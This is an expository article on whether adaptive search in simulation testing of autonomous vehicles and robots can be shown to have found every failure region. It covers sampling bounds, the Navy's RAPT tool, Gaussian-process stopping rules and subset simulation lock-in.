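# Knowing when adaptive failure search has found all failure regions

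## What it would take to have found every failure region

Simulation testing of an autonomous system means repeatedly running the software that controls a car, a vessel or a surgical robot in a computer model of its surroundings, and changing the conditions between runs. The aim is to find the conditions under which the system fails before it meets them in the world. A car can meet a practically endless number of combinations of road, weather and traffic, so testers often let an algorithm use the result of each run to choose the next. Such algorithms are good at finding failures, but a tester can't tell whether an algorithm has found them all without first defining "all" and setting the size below which a failure region doesn't count.

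### A pedestrian and three variables

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses the example of a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of a car in the evening. The danger depends on the car's initial speed, the visibility and the distance between the car and the pedestrian. A tester might let the speed range from 20 to 70 km/h, the visibility from 50 to 250 metres and the distance from 10 to 60 metres. Each choice of three values is one scenario. The *scenario space* is the set of all scenarios that the chosen variables and ranges allow, which here is a three-dimensional box with one dimension for each variable. The tester also needs a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding from a run's outcome whether the run failed. Here the obvious rule is that a run fails if the car touches the pedestrian.

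A *failure region* is a connected set of scenarios in which the system fails its requirement. There is probably a large one in the corner of the box where the car is fast and the pedestrian is close. The surface of a failure region is part of the *performance boundary*, the set of scenarios where a small change turns success into failure or one behaviour into another.

Now suppose the car's software changes from one detection method to another in moderate haze and briefly loses the pedestrian. Between 30 and 35 km/h, with a visibility of 80 to 100 metres and a distance of 20 to 25 metres, the car brakes too late. Everywhere around those values, it stops well short of the pedestrian. This is a *failure pocket*, a small failure region isolated from the others. It spans a tenth of each variable's range, so it fills a thousandth of the box.

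An *adaptive search* is a test procedure that uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. Zhang and colleagues call it guided search, as opposed to naive search, whose samples are mutually independent. In this box, an adaptive search would soon reach the large corner region. It could then trace that region's boundary to the centimetre without ever testing a scenario in the pocket.

### Three meanings of "complete"

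A tester who calls a search complete may mean that it has explored the scenario space, found all the critical scenarios (those that could lead to harm), or found all the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. Zhang and colleagues separate these claims and regard the one about weaknesses as the most important for safety. They note that the shares of weaknesses and critical scenarios found are both hard to measure. Testers do measure exploration, by counting samples or tested combinations of values. The papers they reviewed had not sufficiently discussed how the three relate.

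A search can test every part of a scenario space and still miss ways of failing. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. The scenarios varied in two angles of the needle and its depth. The researchers divided the feasible part of this space into 5,075 cells and ran a test in every one. These tests exposed three of the seven ways of failing recorded over the whole study, which were told apart by the path of the needle tip up to its first violation. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenarios that score as most dangerous and recombines and alters them, visited only about 12% of the cells in an average run, yet four such runs recorded all seven.

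The comparison somewhat favors the genetic algorithm, which used 18,412 tests and started with knowledge of risky areas from earlier trials. But random testing with the same number of tests and no such knowledge still found six ways of failing, so the grid does have a real weakness, which is that one test in a cell reveals little about the rest of the cell. There may also be more than seven ways of failing, since seven is only the number observed, and one of those appeared only once in all the tests of that robot.

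A test may fall inside a failure region without being recorded as a failure. Testers of driving systems often use time-to-collision, the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes, as their score. Zhang and colleagues point out that a version computed only along the direction of travel will miss collisions from the side. A crude simulator can also hide failures. If it renders haze too cleanly, the pocket in the pedestrian example disappears. Jiang and colleagues had to make their oracle check the straight line between successive recorded positions of the needle tip, because the tip could pass through tissue between two harmless recorded positions. A fault of the simulator can also be mistaken for a fault of the system, so *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in generated driving simulations, counts valid failures, distinct failure modes and artefacts separately.

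Even a tester who has found every critical scenario in the box can miss weaknesses, because the box contains only scenarios that its variables can express. If the simulated pedestrian always walks at constant speed, no scenario contains one who stops halfway and turns back, so the search cannot find a weakness that only such a pedestrian would trigger. Zhang and colleagues list missing factors and oversimplified models of other road users among the reasons a complete search of a scenario space can leave weaknesses undiscovered.

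A known failure region can also contain a weakness that the tester has missed. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of the robot's controller, one with a defect that acts only when two motors approach their limits and one with the defect repaired. The defective version failed in 95.5% of the genetic algorithm's tests near those limits, and the repaired version failed in 93.7%. Because most scenarios there failed for other reasons, they could see the change in the overall failure rate but could not attribute any single failure to the defect.

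It also matters whether one counts scenarios or regions. If the corner region in the pedestrian example fills a fifth of the box, a search that perfectly maps only that region has found more than 99% of all failing scenarios but one of the two failure regions. *Region recall* is the share of all true failure regions that a search has found. Finding a high share of failing scenarios is not evidence of high region recall.

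### Blocks, strips and points

Research on ordinary software has long studied the same geometry, with program inputs in place of scenarios. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes three failure patterns that Chan and colleagues first identified, and gives a small faulty program for each.

- In a **block** pattern the failing inputs fill one or a few compact areas. The example program computes a wrong result whenever both of its inputs lie between 0 and 10.
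- In a **strip** pattern they form a long, narrow band. A program that compares an input with 0 where it should compare it with 1 goes wrong for every value between the two, whatever the other input is.
- In a **point** pattern they lie scattered as single inputs or tiny clusters. The example program fails when both of its inputs are divisible by four.

The categories are loose. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) counts a circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. In the pedestrian example, the haze pocket is a small block. A rule that starts braking one metre too late could produce a strip, which in three dimensions is a thin sheet running across the box.

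Blocks and strips seem to be more common than points. Chen and colleagues cite several independent studies in which failing inputs clustered together, including Ammann and Knight's work on hypothetical missile-control programs, whose failure regions were locally continuous "at the resolution used in scanning". The resolution matters because a scan cannot show islands smaller than its spacing. All this evidence comes from conventional programs, so it is an assumption that failures cluster the same way in a driving system with learned components.

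When failures cluster, a passing test makes nearby inputs less likely to fail. Adaptive random testing uses this to choose tests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic algorithm, which draws a few random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. In some experiments this halved the number of tests before the first failure. It helps least with point patterns, where a passing test gives almost no information about nearby inputs.

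The chance that an independent random test hits a failure region depends on the region's size, not its shape. In the point example, the failing inputs make up a sixteenth of all pairs of whole numbers, so random testing needs sixteen tries on average to hit one of them. Finding all of them would take far longer, but they all come from the same faulty line, and the first one may be enough to repair it. A small isolated block such as the haze pocket is harder to find because it has little volume and there is no other region with the same cause that might reveal it.

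### The probability of missing a region

The size of a region translates directly into a number of runs. Rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1, so that the scenario space becomes a cube of volume 1, and let *v* be the volume of a failure region. A run placed uniformly at random misses the region with probability 1 − *v*. If the runs are independent, all *N* of them miss it with probability

(1 − *v*)^*N*.

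For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the probability that all *N* runs miss, (1 − *v*)^*N*, must be at most 0.05. This requires *N* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *v*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *v*) is about −*v* for small *v*, the tester needs roughly 3/*v* runs, or about 4.6/*v* for a 99% chance. Jiang and colleagues chose their budget of 4,603 tests this way. If that many independent tests all pass, a tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.1%.

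The metre-thick sheet from the late braking rule fills 2% of the box, so about 150 runs will probably hit it. The haze pocket fills a thousandth of the box, so hitting it would take about 3,000 runs. A pocket's volume shrinks quickly as variables are added, because it is a product with one factor for each variable.

| Variables | Volume of a pocket spanning a tenth of each | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Width of pocket that 3,000 runs would hit with 95% probability |
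|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10% of each range |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 32% |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 30 billion | 50% |

At a minute per run, 3,000 runs take 50 hours on one machine and 3 million take almost six years. Independent runs can proceed in parallel, but no practical number of machines makes ten variables manageable at this resolution. As the last column shows, a tester limited to 3,000 runs with ten variables can be confident only of hitting regions that cover at least half the range of every variable. The number of runs needed grows only with the variables that affect the failure. If the haze pocket exists at every value of three further variables, its volume is still a thousandth of the space and 3,000 runs are still enough.

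The formula applies to a single region whose location is fixed before sampling starts. This is true of real failure regions, since the faults are already in the software, but not of the empty gaps that a tester notices between the sampled points afterwards. For a 95% chance of hitting every one of ten regions of volume *v*, about 5.3/*v* runs are enough, or 5,300 in the pedestrian example. *v* is the region's volume only if the runs are sampled uniformly. If the tester draws speeds and distances with the frequencies of real traffic, *v* is the probability of meeting the region in that traffic. Only 9 of the 45 studies that Zhang and colleagues examined on this point used realistic frequencies.

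Uniform sampling can support the claim, at a stated confidence, that no failure region above a stated size remains, but no finite number of runs can rule out failure regions of every size.

### Why the formula fails for adaptive search, and why testers use it anyway

The exponent *N* in the formula stands for *N* equal chances of hitting the region, which adaptive search does not provide. The probability that a given run lands in the haze pocket depends on where earlier results have sent the search, and it can drop to zero. Suppose a tester spends 200 runs uniformly, discovers the corner region, and lets the algorithm place the other 2,800 along its boundary. The chance of having missed the pocket is then 0.999^200, or 82%. If all 3,000 runs had been uniform, it would have been 5%. The report to the client could list 3,000 runs in both cases. Concentrating runs on failures already found while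 leaving other space unexplored is called lock-in.

Failure rates lose their meaning in the same way under adaptive search. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, about 3% of random tests failed, which is an estimate of how much of the space is dangerous. On the same controller, 89% of the tests chosen by the genetic algorithm failed, but that rate measures how well the algorithm finds failures.

Testers use adaptive search because it directs tests toward likely failures. When failures are rare, nearly all independent runs pass, and every failure found early is one that engineers can repair. The genetic algorithm produced about 26 times as many failures per test as random sampling. The gain is usually smaller when real trials are limited. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), which uses easy-to-run substitutes to decide which tests are worth running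 on the real system, claims up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines. Counts like these can still consist largely of one failure found repeatedly, which is the reason *WM-Cov* gives for not treating a high yield as sufficient.

Adaptive search is also far better at describing a region once it has found a failure there. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) start from one failing input and step outwards in a fixed direction until a test passes. They then turn back, halve the step, and repeat until they are as close to the edge as they want. Ten halvings reduce the uncertainty about the edge's position roughly a thousandfold, and repeating the search in a few dozen directions gives an outline. To keep the problem simple, they assume that there is only one failure region and that it is convex, which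 they admit is a strong assumption. The procedure gives no information about a second region.

Clever test selection helps least in finding the first failure in a region. Huang and colleagues cite Chen and Merkel's result that even a tester who knows a failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, cannot reduce the expected number of tests before the first failure to less than half of what random testing needs. Adaptive searches beat this limit because they use a graded score, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian, and can move toward near misses. That works for the corner region, where the margin shrinks steadily as the car gets faster. It doesn't work for the haze pocket, because the car stops with room to spare right up to the pocket's edge, so the scores outside it don't show which way to search.

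## The Navy's undersea-vehicle search and the limits of smooth models

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) is an adaptive search for testing the control software of unmanned underwater vehicles. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it for naval test ranges, which can run only a few trials in the water. RAPT simulates many missions and recommends which ones to repeat at sea. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a dissertation by the engineer who led the work on RAPT's algorithms, gives the fullest account.

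RAPT looks for performance boundaries rather than failures. Testers learn little from a mission whose outcome is certain. Two almost identical missions that end differently are more informative, because their few differences point to the cause. Since a performance boundary surrounds every failure region, a search that found all the boundaries would also have found all the failure regions.

### Eighteen variables and four outcomes

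In the largest study that Mullins reports, the simulated vehicle works in a square of sea three kilometres wide. It must survey three areas in a given order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window and return to a recovery point. It must not hit an obstacle, enter a no-go area or leave the square. Eighteen variables define a scenario. Fourteen are coordinates that place the transmission area, the no-go area, three small obstacles and two long barriers. The other four are the start time (which determines the tidal current), the start and length of the transmission window, and the order of the surveys.

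The test oracle gives each run two yes-or-no scores, one for completing the mission and one for staying safe. The scores allow four outcomes, which Mullins calls performance modes, and a boundary could separate any of the six pairs of modes. He gave the vehicle imperfect decision-making so that the four modes would occur more evenly.

A search could find all six types of boundary and still miss some boundaries. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that a system with only two modes can have any number of boundaries if its behaviour keeps switching back and forth across the scenario space.

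### How RAPT chooses the next run

The 2017 version of RAPT uses a *Gaussian process*, a common kind of surrogate model. A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that learns from past runs and predicts the score at untried scenarios. A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, and its *length scale* is the distance over which that similarity fades. If the length scale for the start time is two hours, missions that start ten minutes apart should score almost the same, but the score of a mission at midnight is almost no help in predicting the score of one at eight in the morning. For every untried scenario, the model produces a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. This uncertainty is close to zero at scenarios already run and grows with distance from them.

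RAPT combines the two to give each candidate scenario a value:

value = (steepness of the predicted score)^*g* × (uncertainty)^*v*,

where *g* and *v* are settings that the tester can adjust. A candidate ranks high if the predicted score changes sharply there and few runs lie nearby. RAPT starts with a random batch of runs and fits the model. It then draws a random pool of candidates, runs those with the highest values, refits the model and repeats.

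Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, which rules it out for hundreds of thousands of runs. The dissertation therefore adds a simpler method that uses only the completed runs nearest to a candidate. It replaces steepness with the variance of those runs' scores, and uncertainty with their average distance from the candidate. For the 18-variable study, Mullins also stretched the variables that seemed to influence the outcome most.

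Because the formula is a product, a candidate whose nearest runs all had the same score has a value of zero, however far away those runs are. This is the situation around the haze pocket in the pedestrian example. The search would enter such a pocket only if the random first batch hit it, or if the pool contained too few candidates with a higher value. Mullins describes the formula as a balance between exploring and refining, but it explores mainly where results already disagree. The Gaussian-process version has a milder form of this weakness because its predicted score is rarely perfectly flat.

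The search ends when it has used all the runs the tester allotted. RAPT does not check for undiscovered boundaries, so the end of a search is not evidence that it has found them all.

### Tests on functions with known boundaries

Before using the search on a vehicle, its developers tried it on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew. One function, called Custom2D, is a landscape of peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. The two Plates functions start from a set of labelled seed points and give every other point the label of the nearest seed, which produces sharp borders. Mullins and colleagues define coverage as the share of the true boundary that has a sample close by, within 1%. The dissertation reports how many samples each method needed to reach 90% coverage:

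| Function | Evenly spread samples | Gaussian-process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2D (two variables) | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Plates2D (two variables) | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Plates3D (three variables) | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

Where the borders are sharp, the nearest-neighbour search needed about half as many samples as an even spread. That saving is small compared with the effect of adding a third variable, which multiplied the number of samples by 24 for both methods. The same results table gives the nearest-neighbour search only 59% coverage of Plates2D after 1,000 samples, although it had supposedly reached 90% after 500, so the two figures cannot come from the same measurement. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

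These functions are also an easy test of whether a search misses regions. Like a high share of failing scenarios, 90% coverage doesn't rule out missing several whole pockets, because a small pocket has little boundary. The regions in the Plates functions also adjoin one another, so a search that follows one border tends to reach the next. This construction tends not to produce an isolated pocket inside a large region of success.

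Mullins noticed that once a two-dimensional search had covered the whole boundary, a growing share of its samples fell elsewhere, apparently because it had begun to explore. This share has two problems as a stopping signal. A tester can't calculate it on a real system without knowing the true boundaries, and samples would also start to spread out once the search had exhausted the boundaries it had found, whether or not others existed.

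### What the search missed at Keyport

For the 18-variable mission, Mullins submitted a million evenly spread runs, of which 850,000 were valid, and a million adaptive runs, of which 883,000 were valid. The adaptive search sampled the rare modes more often. Compared with the even spread, the most common type of boundary made up a 20% smaller share of the adaptive search's boundary samples, and the share of every other type was at least half again as large. The adaptive samples were also about 10% closer to a boundary on average. Mullins could not calculate coverage because nobody knew where the true boundaries were. The comparison shows that the adaptive search was more productive than an even spread, but not how much either missed.

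Even 850,000 evenly spread runs cover an 18-dimensional space only sparsely. If the runs were independent, they would have a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills about 3.5 millionths of the space. A region of that volume spans about half the range of every variable. If only three variables affect the failure, it spans 1.5% of the range of each of those three.

More direct evidence of missed boundaries comes from the preparations for sea trials at the Navy's Keyport range in November 2017. Mullins reduced the mission to 13 variables and generated 150,000 scenarios, of which 123,000 ran to completion. He gave a fifth of the budget to global search, in effect an *exploration reserve*, the part of a test budget spent on samples chosen without regard to earlier results. From the completed runs, his team chose five pairs of scenarios to test in the water, with the two scenarios in each pair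 on opposite sides of a boundary they wanted to demonstrate.

They then simulated about 2,000 slightly altered copies of each of these scenarios. Three of the five pairs had nearby boundaries that the original search had not revealed. One pair was supposed to show where the vehicle abandons a waypoint. In the original data, that boundary was 0.34 away, in units that scale each variable's range to 1. The new runs showed a different boundary about 0.05 away, where a slight change in fuel determined whether the vehicle went back to finish its surveys.

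The missed boundaries separated finer kinds of behaviour, such as completing one survey area or two, while the search had tracked only the overall mission and safety scores. So the check doesn't prove that RAPT had missed a failure region. But these boundaries lay right next to ten scenarios that engineers had chosen for close study, and the search probably mapped the rest of the space no better.

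The sea trials could not show whether RAPT had found every boundary either. The real currents were very different from the simulated ones, which shifted the boundaries, and for two pairs the team had to adjust the fuel or the time window before the predicted contrast appeared. After those adjustments, the vehicle had shown all five intended contrasts. This is good evidence that the boundaries RAPT found were real, but trials placed on known boundaries had almost no chance of revealing others.

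Mullins says the aim is to "fully discover and characterize all possible performance boundaries", but he doesn't claim that the search achieves this. In explaining the check at Keyport, he warns that there may be boundaries the search failed to discover. He recommends designing tests iteratively, with a broad search followed by denser runs in regions of interest. By 2018 the laboratory had installed RAPT at Keyport for designing further tests.

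### If-then decisions and a smooth model

A Gaussian process works well when the score changes gradually, as a car's stopping distance does with its speed, but decision software often contains thresholds. In the mission that Mullins and colleagues simulated in 2017, the controller estimates the distance left to travel and turns for home as soon as that distance exceeds what the battery allows. One more metre of detour can produce a completely different path. Mullins starts his dissertation from the premise that the performance of autonomous vehicles is inherently discontinuous.

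*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a later experiment with 40,000 scenarios and five variables, in which each scenario was run ten times with random navigation errors and currents. According to the dissertation's analysis of this experiment, missions that started between about two and three in the morning met the strongest tide. The controller calculated that the vehicle lacked the fuel to go on, and the vehicle turned back well short of a survey area. In missions that started at other hours, it almost always reached the area or came close. This switch in behavior was visible only in the distance between the vehicle and the area. The yes-or-no score for mission success hid it, because navigation errors often made the vehicle miss the small area even when it did not turn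 back.

A jump like this can cause two kinds of error in a Gaussian process. If runs lie on both sides of the jump, the model joins them with a smooth slope, which blurs the boundary's position. This does little harm, because the search adds runs where the slope is steep and the predictions are near zero. If the jump leads into a narrow pocket and back out between two runs with similar scores, the model draws an almost flat line across the pocket. The predictions then give the search no reason to place a run there, and the model's uncertainty is low because there are nearby runs on both sides.

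### A stopping rule that is satisfied too soon

RAPT stops at a fixed budget, but many other searches let the surrogate decide when to stop. A common rule comes from structural reliability, the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a structure is to fail. The score is positive for a safe design and negative for a failure. The search stops when

|predicted score| / standard deviation ≥ 2

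at every candidate. If the model is right, a candidate that just meets this limit has a 2.3% chance of being on the wrong side of zero. Until all candidates pass, the search runs the one with the lowest ratio and refits the model.

Suppose a tester varies only the start time of the mission that depends on the tide, from midnight to noon. The score is the number of metres by which the vehicle gets inside the survey area, and it is negative if the vehicle misses. The vehicle turns back only if it starts between 2:20 and 2:40, and then it misses the area by 300 metres. The tester runs the mission on every full hour, and all 13 runs succeed with a score of 50 metres.

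Suppose also that the model assumes scores scattered around an average of 50 metres with a standard deviation of 40 metres, and a length scale *ℓ* of two hours. With no data the ratio is 50/40, or 1.25, so the search has to begin. After the 13 runs the model predicts 50 metres everywhere. Its uncertainty at 2:30 depends mostly on the runs at 2:00 and 3:00. In a standard Gaussian process the correlation between the scores at two start times *d* hours apart is

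*r*(*d*) = exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²),

and the standard deviation halfway between two runs an hour apart is

40 × √(1 − 2*r*(½)² / (1 + *r*(1))) ≈ 1.8 metres.

The other runs reduce it further. The ratio is therefore at least 28 at 2:30 and at every other start time. The rule stops the search even though the true score at 2:30 is −300 metres, nearly 200 standard deviations below the prediction.

The formula for the uncertainty contains the times of the runs but not their scores. What the model calls uncertainty is really a measure of distance from completed runs, converted into metres with the help of the assumed length scale. Other assumptions give other answers:

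| Assumption about the score | Standard deviation at 2:30 | Ratio | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, length scale 2 hours | 1.8 m | 28 | stop |
| Continuous but jagged, length scale 2 hours | 20 m | 2.5 | stop |
| Smooth, length scale 15 minutes | 39 m | 1.3 | continue |

The jagged version uses the correlation exp(−*d*/*ℓ*), which allows abrupt changes of direction but no jumps. This model is much more conservative, but the search still stops too soon. With a length scale of 15 minutes, the search would go on to test between the hours and find the pocket. But testers usually have the software choose the length scale that best fits the observed scores, and for 13 identical scores that is a long one. The runs that missed the pocket therefore also lower the probability the model assigns to a pocket existing.

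The rule indicates when the boundaries already found are precise enough. If one of the runs had started at 2:30, the model would have predicted a dip around that time, the ratios near its edges would have dropped below 2, and the search would have gone on to locate the edges. But the rule can show that no other boundaries exist only if the score varies as slowly as the model assumes. Without the model, a tester who runs the mission every 20 minutes needs 37 runs and would hit any failure window at least 20 minutes long.

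### Models that allow for jumps

Statisticians have developed surrogates that don't assume one smooth score across the whole space. A tree-partitioned Gaussian process splits the space at thresholds, such as a start time of 2:20, and fits a separate model to each part. A jump Gaussian process predicts the score at a scenario using only the nearby runs it classifies as being on the same side of a suspected jump. Both should predict better than an ordinary Gaussian process near a jump that shows up in the data. Neither would help in the example, because 13 identical scores give no reason to place a split or a jump anywhere. RAPT's developers tested neither model, though Mullins and colleagues suggested letting the length scale vary across the space.

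Another option is to predict only the outcome with a classifier, ignoring the size of the score. In 2019, Mullins and colleagues trained classification trees to separate the two sides of the boundaries they had found, while they made the simulated navigation less and less accurate. The trees eventually did no better than chance for boundaries based on overall success or failure, but their error stayed roughly constant for boundaries based on distances, such as the distance to a waypoint. This suggests that the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of model. The vehicle simulation in the dissertation offers 66 detailed scores, and searching on more of them at once raises the chance of finding every boundary but also dilutes the search, as Mullins and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 article.

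RAPT's nearest-neighbour method belongs to a third group, which looks directly for discontinuities by comparing neighbouring runs. The tests on known functions support it, at least for sharp borders. The method is sensitive to random errors because a single wrong result among correct ones looks like a boundary. When Mullins mislabelled a growing share of samples, up to 10%, its performance fell steeply but stayed above that of evenly spread samples. Like methods in the other two groups, it needs at least one run inside a pocket before it can detect anything there.

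Mullins also tried modelling the controller instead of the score. He trained a neural network to imitate the controller's steering decisions, using 250 scenarios run with the real controller, and then ran simulations with the much faster imitation. The network learned some if-then behaviour, including the decision to turn back when fuel ran low. The advantage over the other approaches is that an imitated decision rule could in principle produce a failure in a scenario that nobody had run. About 87% of the imitation's boundary regions were also boundary regions of the real system. This figure measures precision, not region recall, and Mullins doesn't report what share of the real boundaries the imitation reproduced. Of the scenarios in which the imitation behaved wrongly, 95% lay near a boundary, where a tester would know to be careful. The other 5% lay where its behaviour appeared stable,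 so a tester who relied on the imitation would have had no reason to run the real controller there.

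## Subset simulation: searches that settle on one failure region

*Subset simulation* is a popular search method from structural reliability, the field that also produced the stopping rule in the tide example. It needs no surrogate model. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake, and engineers now also use it to test driving systems. The method estimates a single number, the probability of failure, but it collects many failing scenarios in the process, and these are easy to mistake for a complete map of the failure regions.

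### Reaching rare failures in steps

Subset simulation draws its scenarios from the *operational distribution*, which gives the probability of meeting each scenario in use. Engineers usually rescale the variables first, so each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable scenario is then at the origin, and probability falls with distance from it. As in the tide example, a negative score means failure.

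Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, calculates that a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes a million independent runs to estimate with a standard error of 10%. Subset simulation splits the rare event into a series of more common ones, much as the chance of ten heads in a row is the product of ten chances of one half. With typical settings it works like this:

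1. Draw 500 scenarios at random from the operational distribution and run them all.
2. Keep the 50 with the worst scores. The mildest score among them becomes a threshold that about a tenth of all scenarios fall below.
3. Grow a new batch of 500 from these 50. Each one starts a chain of ten scenarios, in which every step changes the variables slightly at random. The algorithm accepts or refuses changes in such a way that the chain visits scenarios in proportion to their probability, and it refuses any step that would bring the score back above the threshold.
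4. Keep the worst 50 of the new batch, which gives a stricter threshold, and grow the next batch from them. Repeat until at least a tenth of a batch fails.
5. Multiply the shares:

*P* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × … × (share of failures in the last batch).

A failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32, so the search needs five batches. That takes about 2,300 runs, because each new batch reuses the 50 scenarios kept from the previous one. In the same number of independent runs, a tester would expect 0.07 failures and most likely see none.

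### Two scores for the same boundary

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, looked for simple cases in which the method goes wrong, using exactly these settings. One of his systems has two variables and fails if *u*₁ exceeds 5 or *u*₂ falls below −4. The second region is by far the more probable, and the true failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung first used the score

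min(5 − *u*₁, 4 + *u*₂),

which is the distance to the nearer of the two limits. The samples moved to *u*₂ = −4 and the estimate was right. He then replaced 4 + *u*₂ with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same place:

1 / (1 + exp(−2(*u*₂ + 4))) − 0.5.

The same scenarios fail under both scores, but Breitung reports that with the second score the samples moved to *u*₁ = 5 and the estimate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

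The formula as printed should not have this effect. Subset simulation uses only the ranking of the scores. The S-curve never exceeds 0.5, so it is lower than 5 − *u*₁ in practically every scenario of the first batch. It also keeps falling as *u*₂ falls, so the ranking should lead the search straight to *u*₂ = −4. Perhaps the printed formula has lost a scaling factor. Multiplying the curve by ten does not move the failure boundary, but it does create a trap. The worst 50 scenarios of the first batch are then mostly those with *u*₁ above 1.3. A scenario can be among the worst 50 because of its *u*₂ only if *u*₂ is below about −3, and more than half of all first batches contain no such scenario.

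### How the search loses a region

Other researchers have reproduced a different counterexample of Breitung's, in which the system fails if *u*₁ exceeds 4 or *u*₂ exceeds 5. The *u*₁ region accounts for about 99% of the failure probability. The score is the lower of two bent lines:

- Along *u*₁, the line falls gently from 0.85 at the origin to 0.5 at *u*₁ = 3.5, then drops steeply to zero at 4.
- Along *u*₂, the line drops steeply from 2.3 at the origin to 0.3 at *u*₂ = 2, then falls gently to zero at 5.

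In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran subset simulation on this system 100 times with batches of 500, and 77 runs never reached the main region.

A short calculation shows that searches that miss the main region lose it in the second batch. The worst tenth of the first batch splits about evenly between the two directions. The next threshold is a score of roughly 0.27. A scenario gets below it at 2.3 along *u*₂, but has to be beyond 3.7 along *u*₁, because the score in that direction has hardly begun to fall. An ideal second batch would contain, on average, half a scenario beyond 3.7 along *u*₁. If it contains none, the search is very unlikely to find the main region later, because the algorithm generates every new scenario from one it kept.

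This lock-in happens before the search has found any failures. The slope of the score near ordinary scenarios determines where all later samples go, even if the slopes farther out are quite different.

Nothing in the output would show the tester that the search had missed a failure region. The method keeps a tenth of each batch, whether the batch covers one direction or several. The usual error estimate doesn't help because it uses only scenarios from that run, none of which lie in the missed region. Au and Wang, in a textbook on the method, suggest looking for kinks in the curve of estimated probabilities. Their suggestion is for cases where the samples move in the right direction but cannot jump far enough to reach the failure region, and Breitung sees no way to detect his own cases from the same curve. He concedes that larger batches would fix his cases, but the tester would first have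 to know that the answer was wrong. He advises using subset simulation only where a separate method can verify the result.

In another of Breitung's examples, the most probable failures lie behind a barrier of safer scenarios. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, explain that this is harder because a sample that starts from an ordinary scenario and always moves toward worse scores is very unlikely to head toward those failures. Repeated runs disagree widely in the bent-lines example, which might make a tester suspicious, but nearly all runs would miss the same region when there is a barrier, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the search had found all the failure regions.

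### A sound probability from an incomplete map

A search can also lose regions when no slope favours one over another. Breitung's four-region example has the score 15 − |*u*₁*u*₂|, so the system fails whenever both variables are far from zero, whatever their signs. Each quadrant contains one failure region, and all four are equally probable. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times:

| Regions found | Runs |
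|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 9 |

Average region recall was 73%, but only 9 of the 50 runs found every region. Here, runs lose regions by chance. The worst 50 scenarios never split quite evenly among the quadrants, and the imbalance can grow from batch to batch. Once a quadrant is empty, samples are very unlikely to return to it, because the scenarios along the axes between quadrants are the safest.

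Breitung expected that runs which miss regions would underestimate the failure probability. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) checked this in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* with 10,000 runs of a nearly identical example, keeping the worst fifth of each batch instead of the worst tenth. The average estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the true probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. With batches of 4,000, the average was within 4% of the true value. They argue that missing some regions does not cause underestimation here because all the regions are equally important.

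This happens because the estimate is a product of factors. Suppose a run loses one of the four quadrants in its third batch. The first two factors already include that quadrant's share of the probability. Each later factor is the share of the remaining scenarios that get below the next threshold, and by symmetry this share is the same in three quadrants as in four. The product therefore still includes the lost quadrant's probability.

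With unequal regions this no longer works for a single run, but it can still work for the average of many runs. In the bent-line example, Kanjilal and Bect obtained an average of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 runs, against a true value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, although most runs were far too low. A run's final estimate is far too low if its batch contains no scenarios on the way to the main region, and too high if it contains any, because even one is more than the region's proper share. The 100 runs by Kinnear and DiazDelaO averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The 77 unsuccessful runs can have contributed very little to that average, so the other 23 must have given about 10⁻⁴ each, three times the true value, and hardly any individual run came close to the truth.

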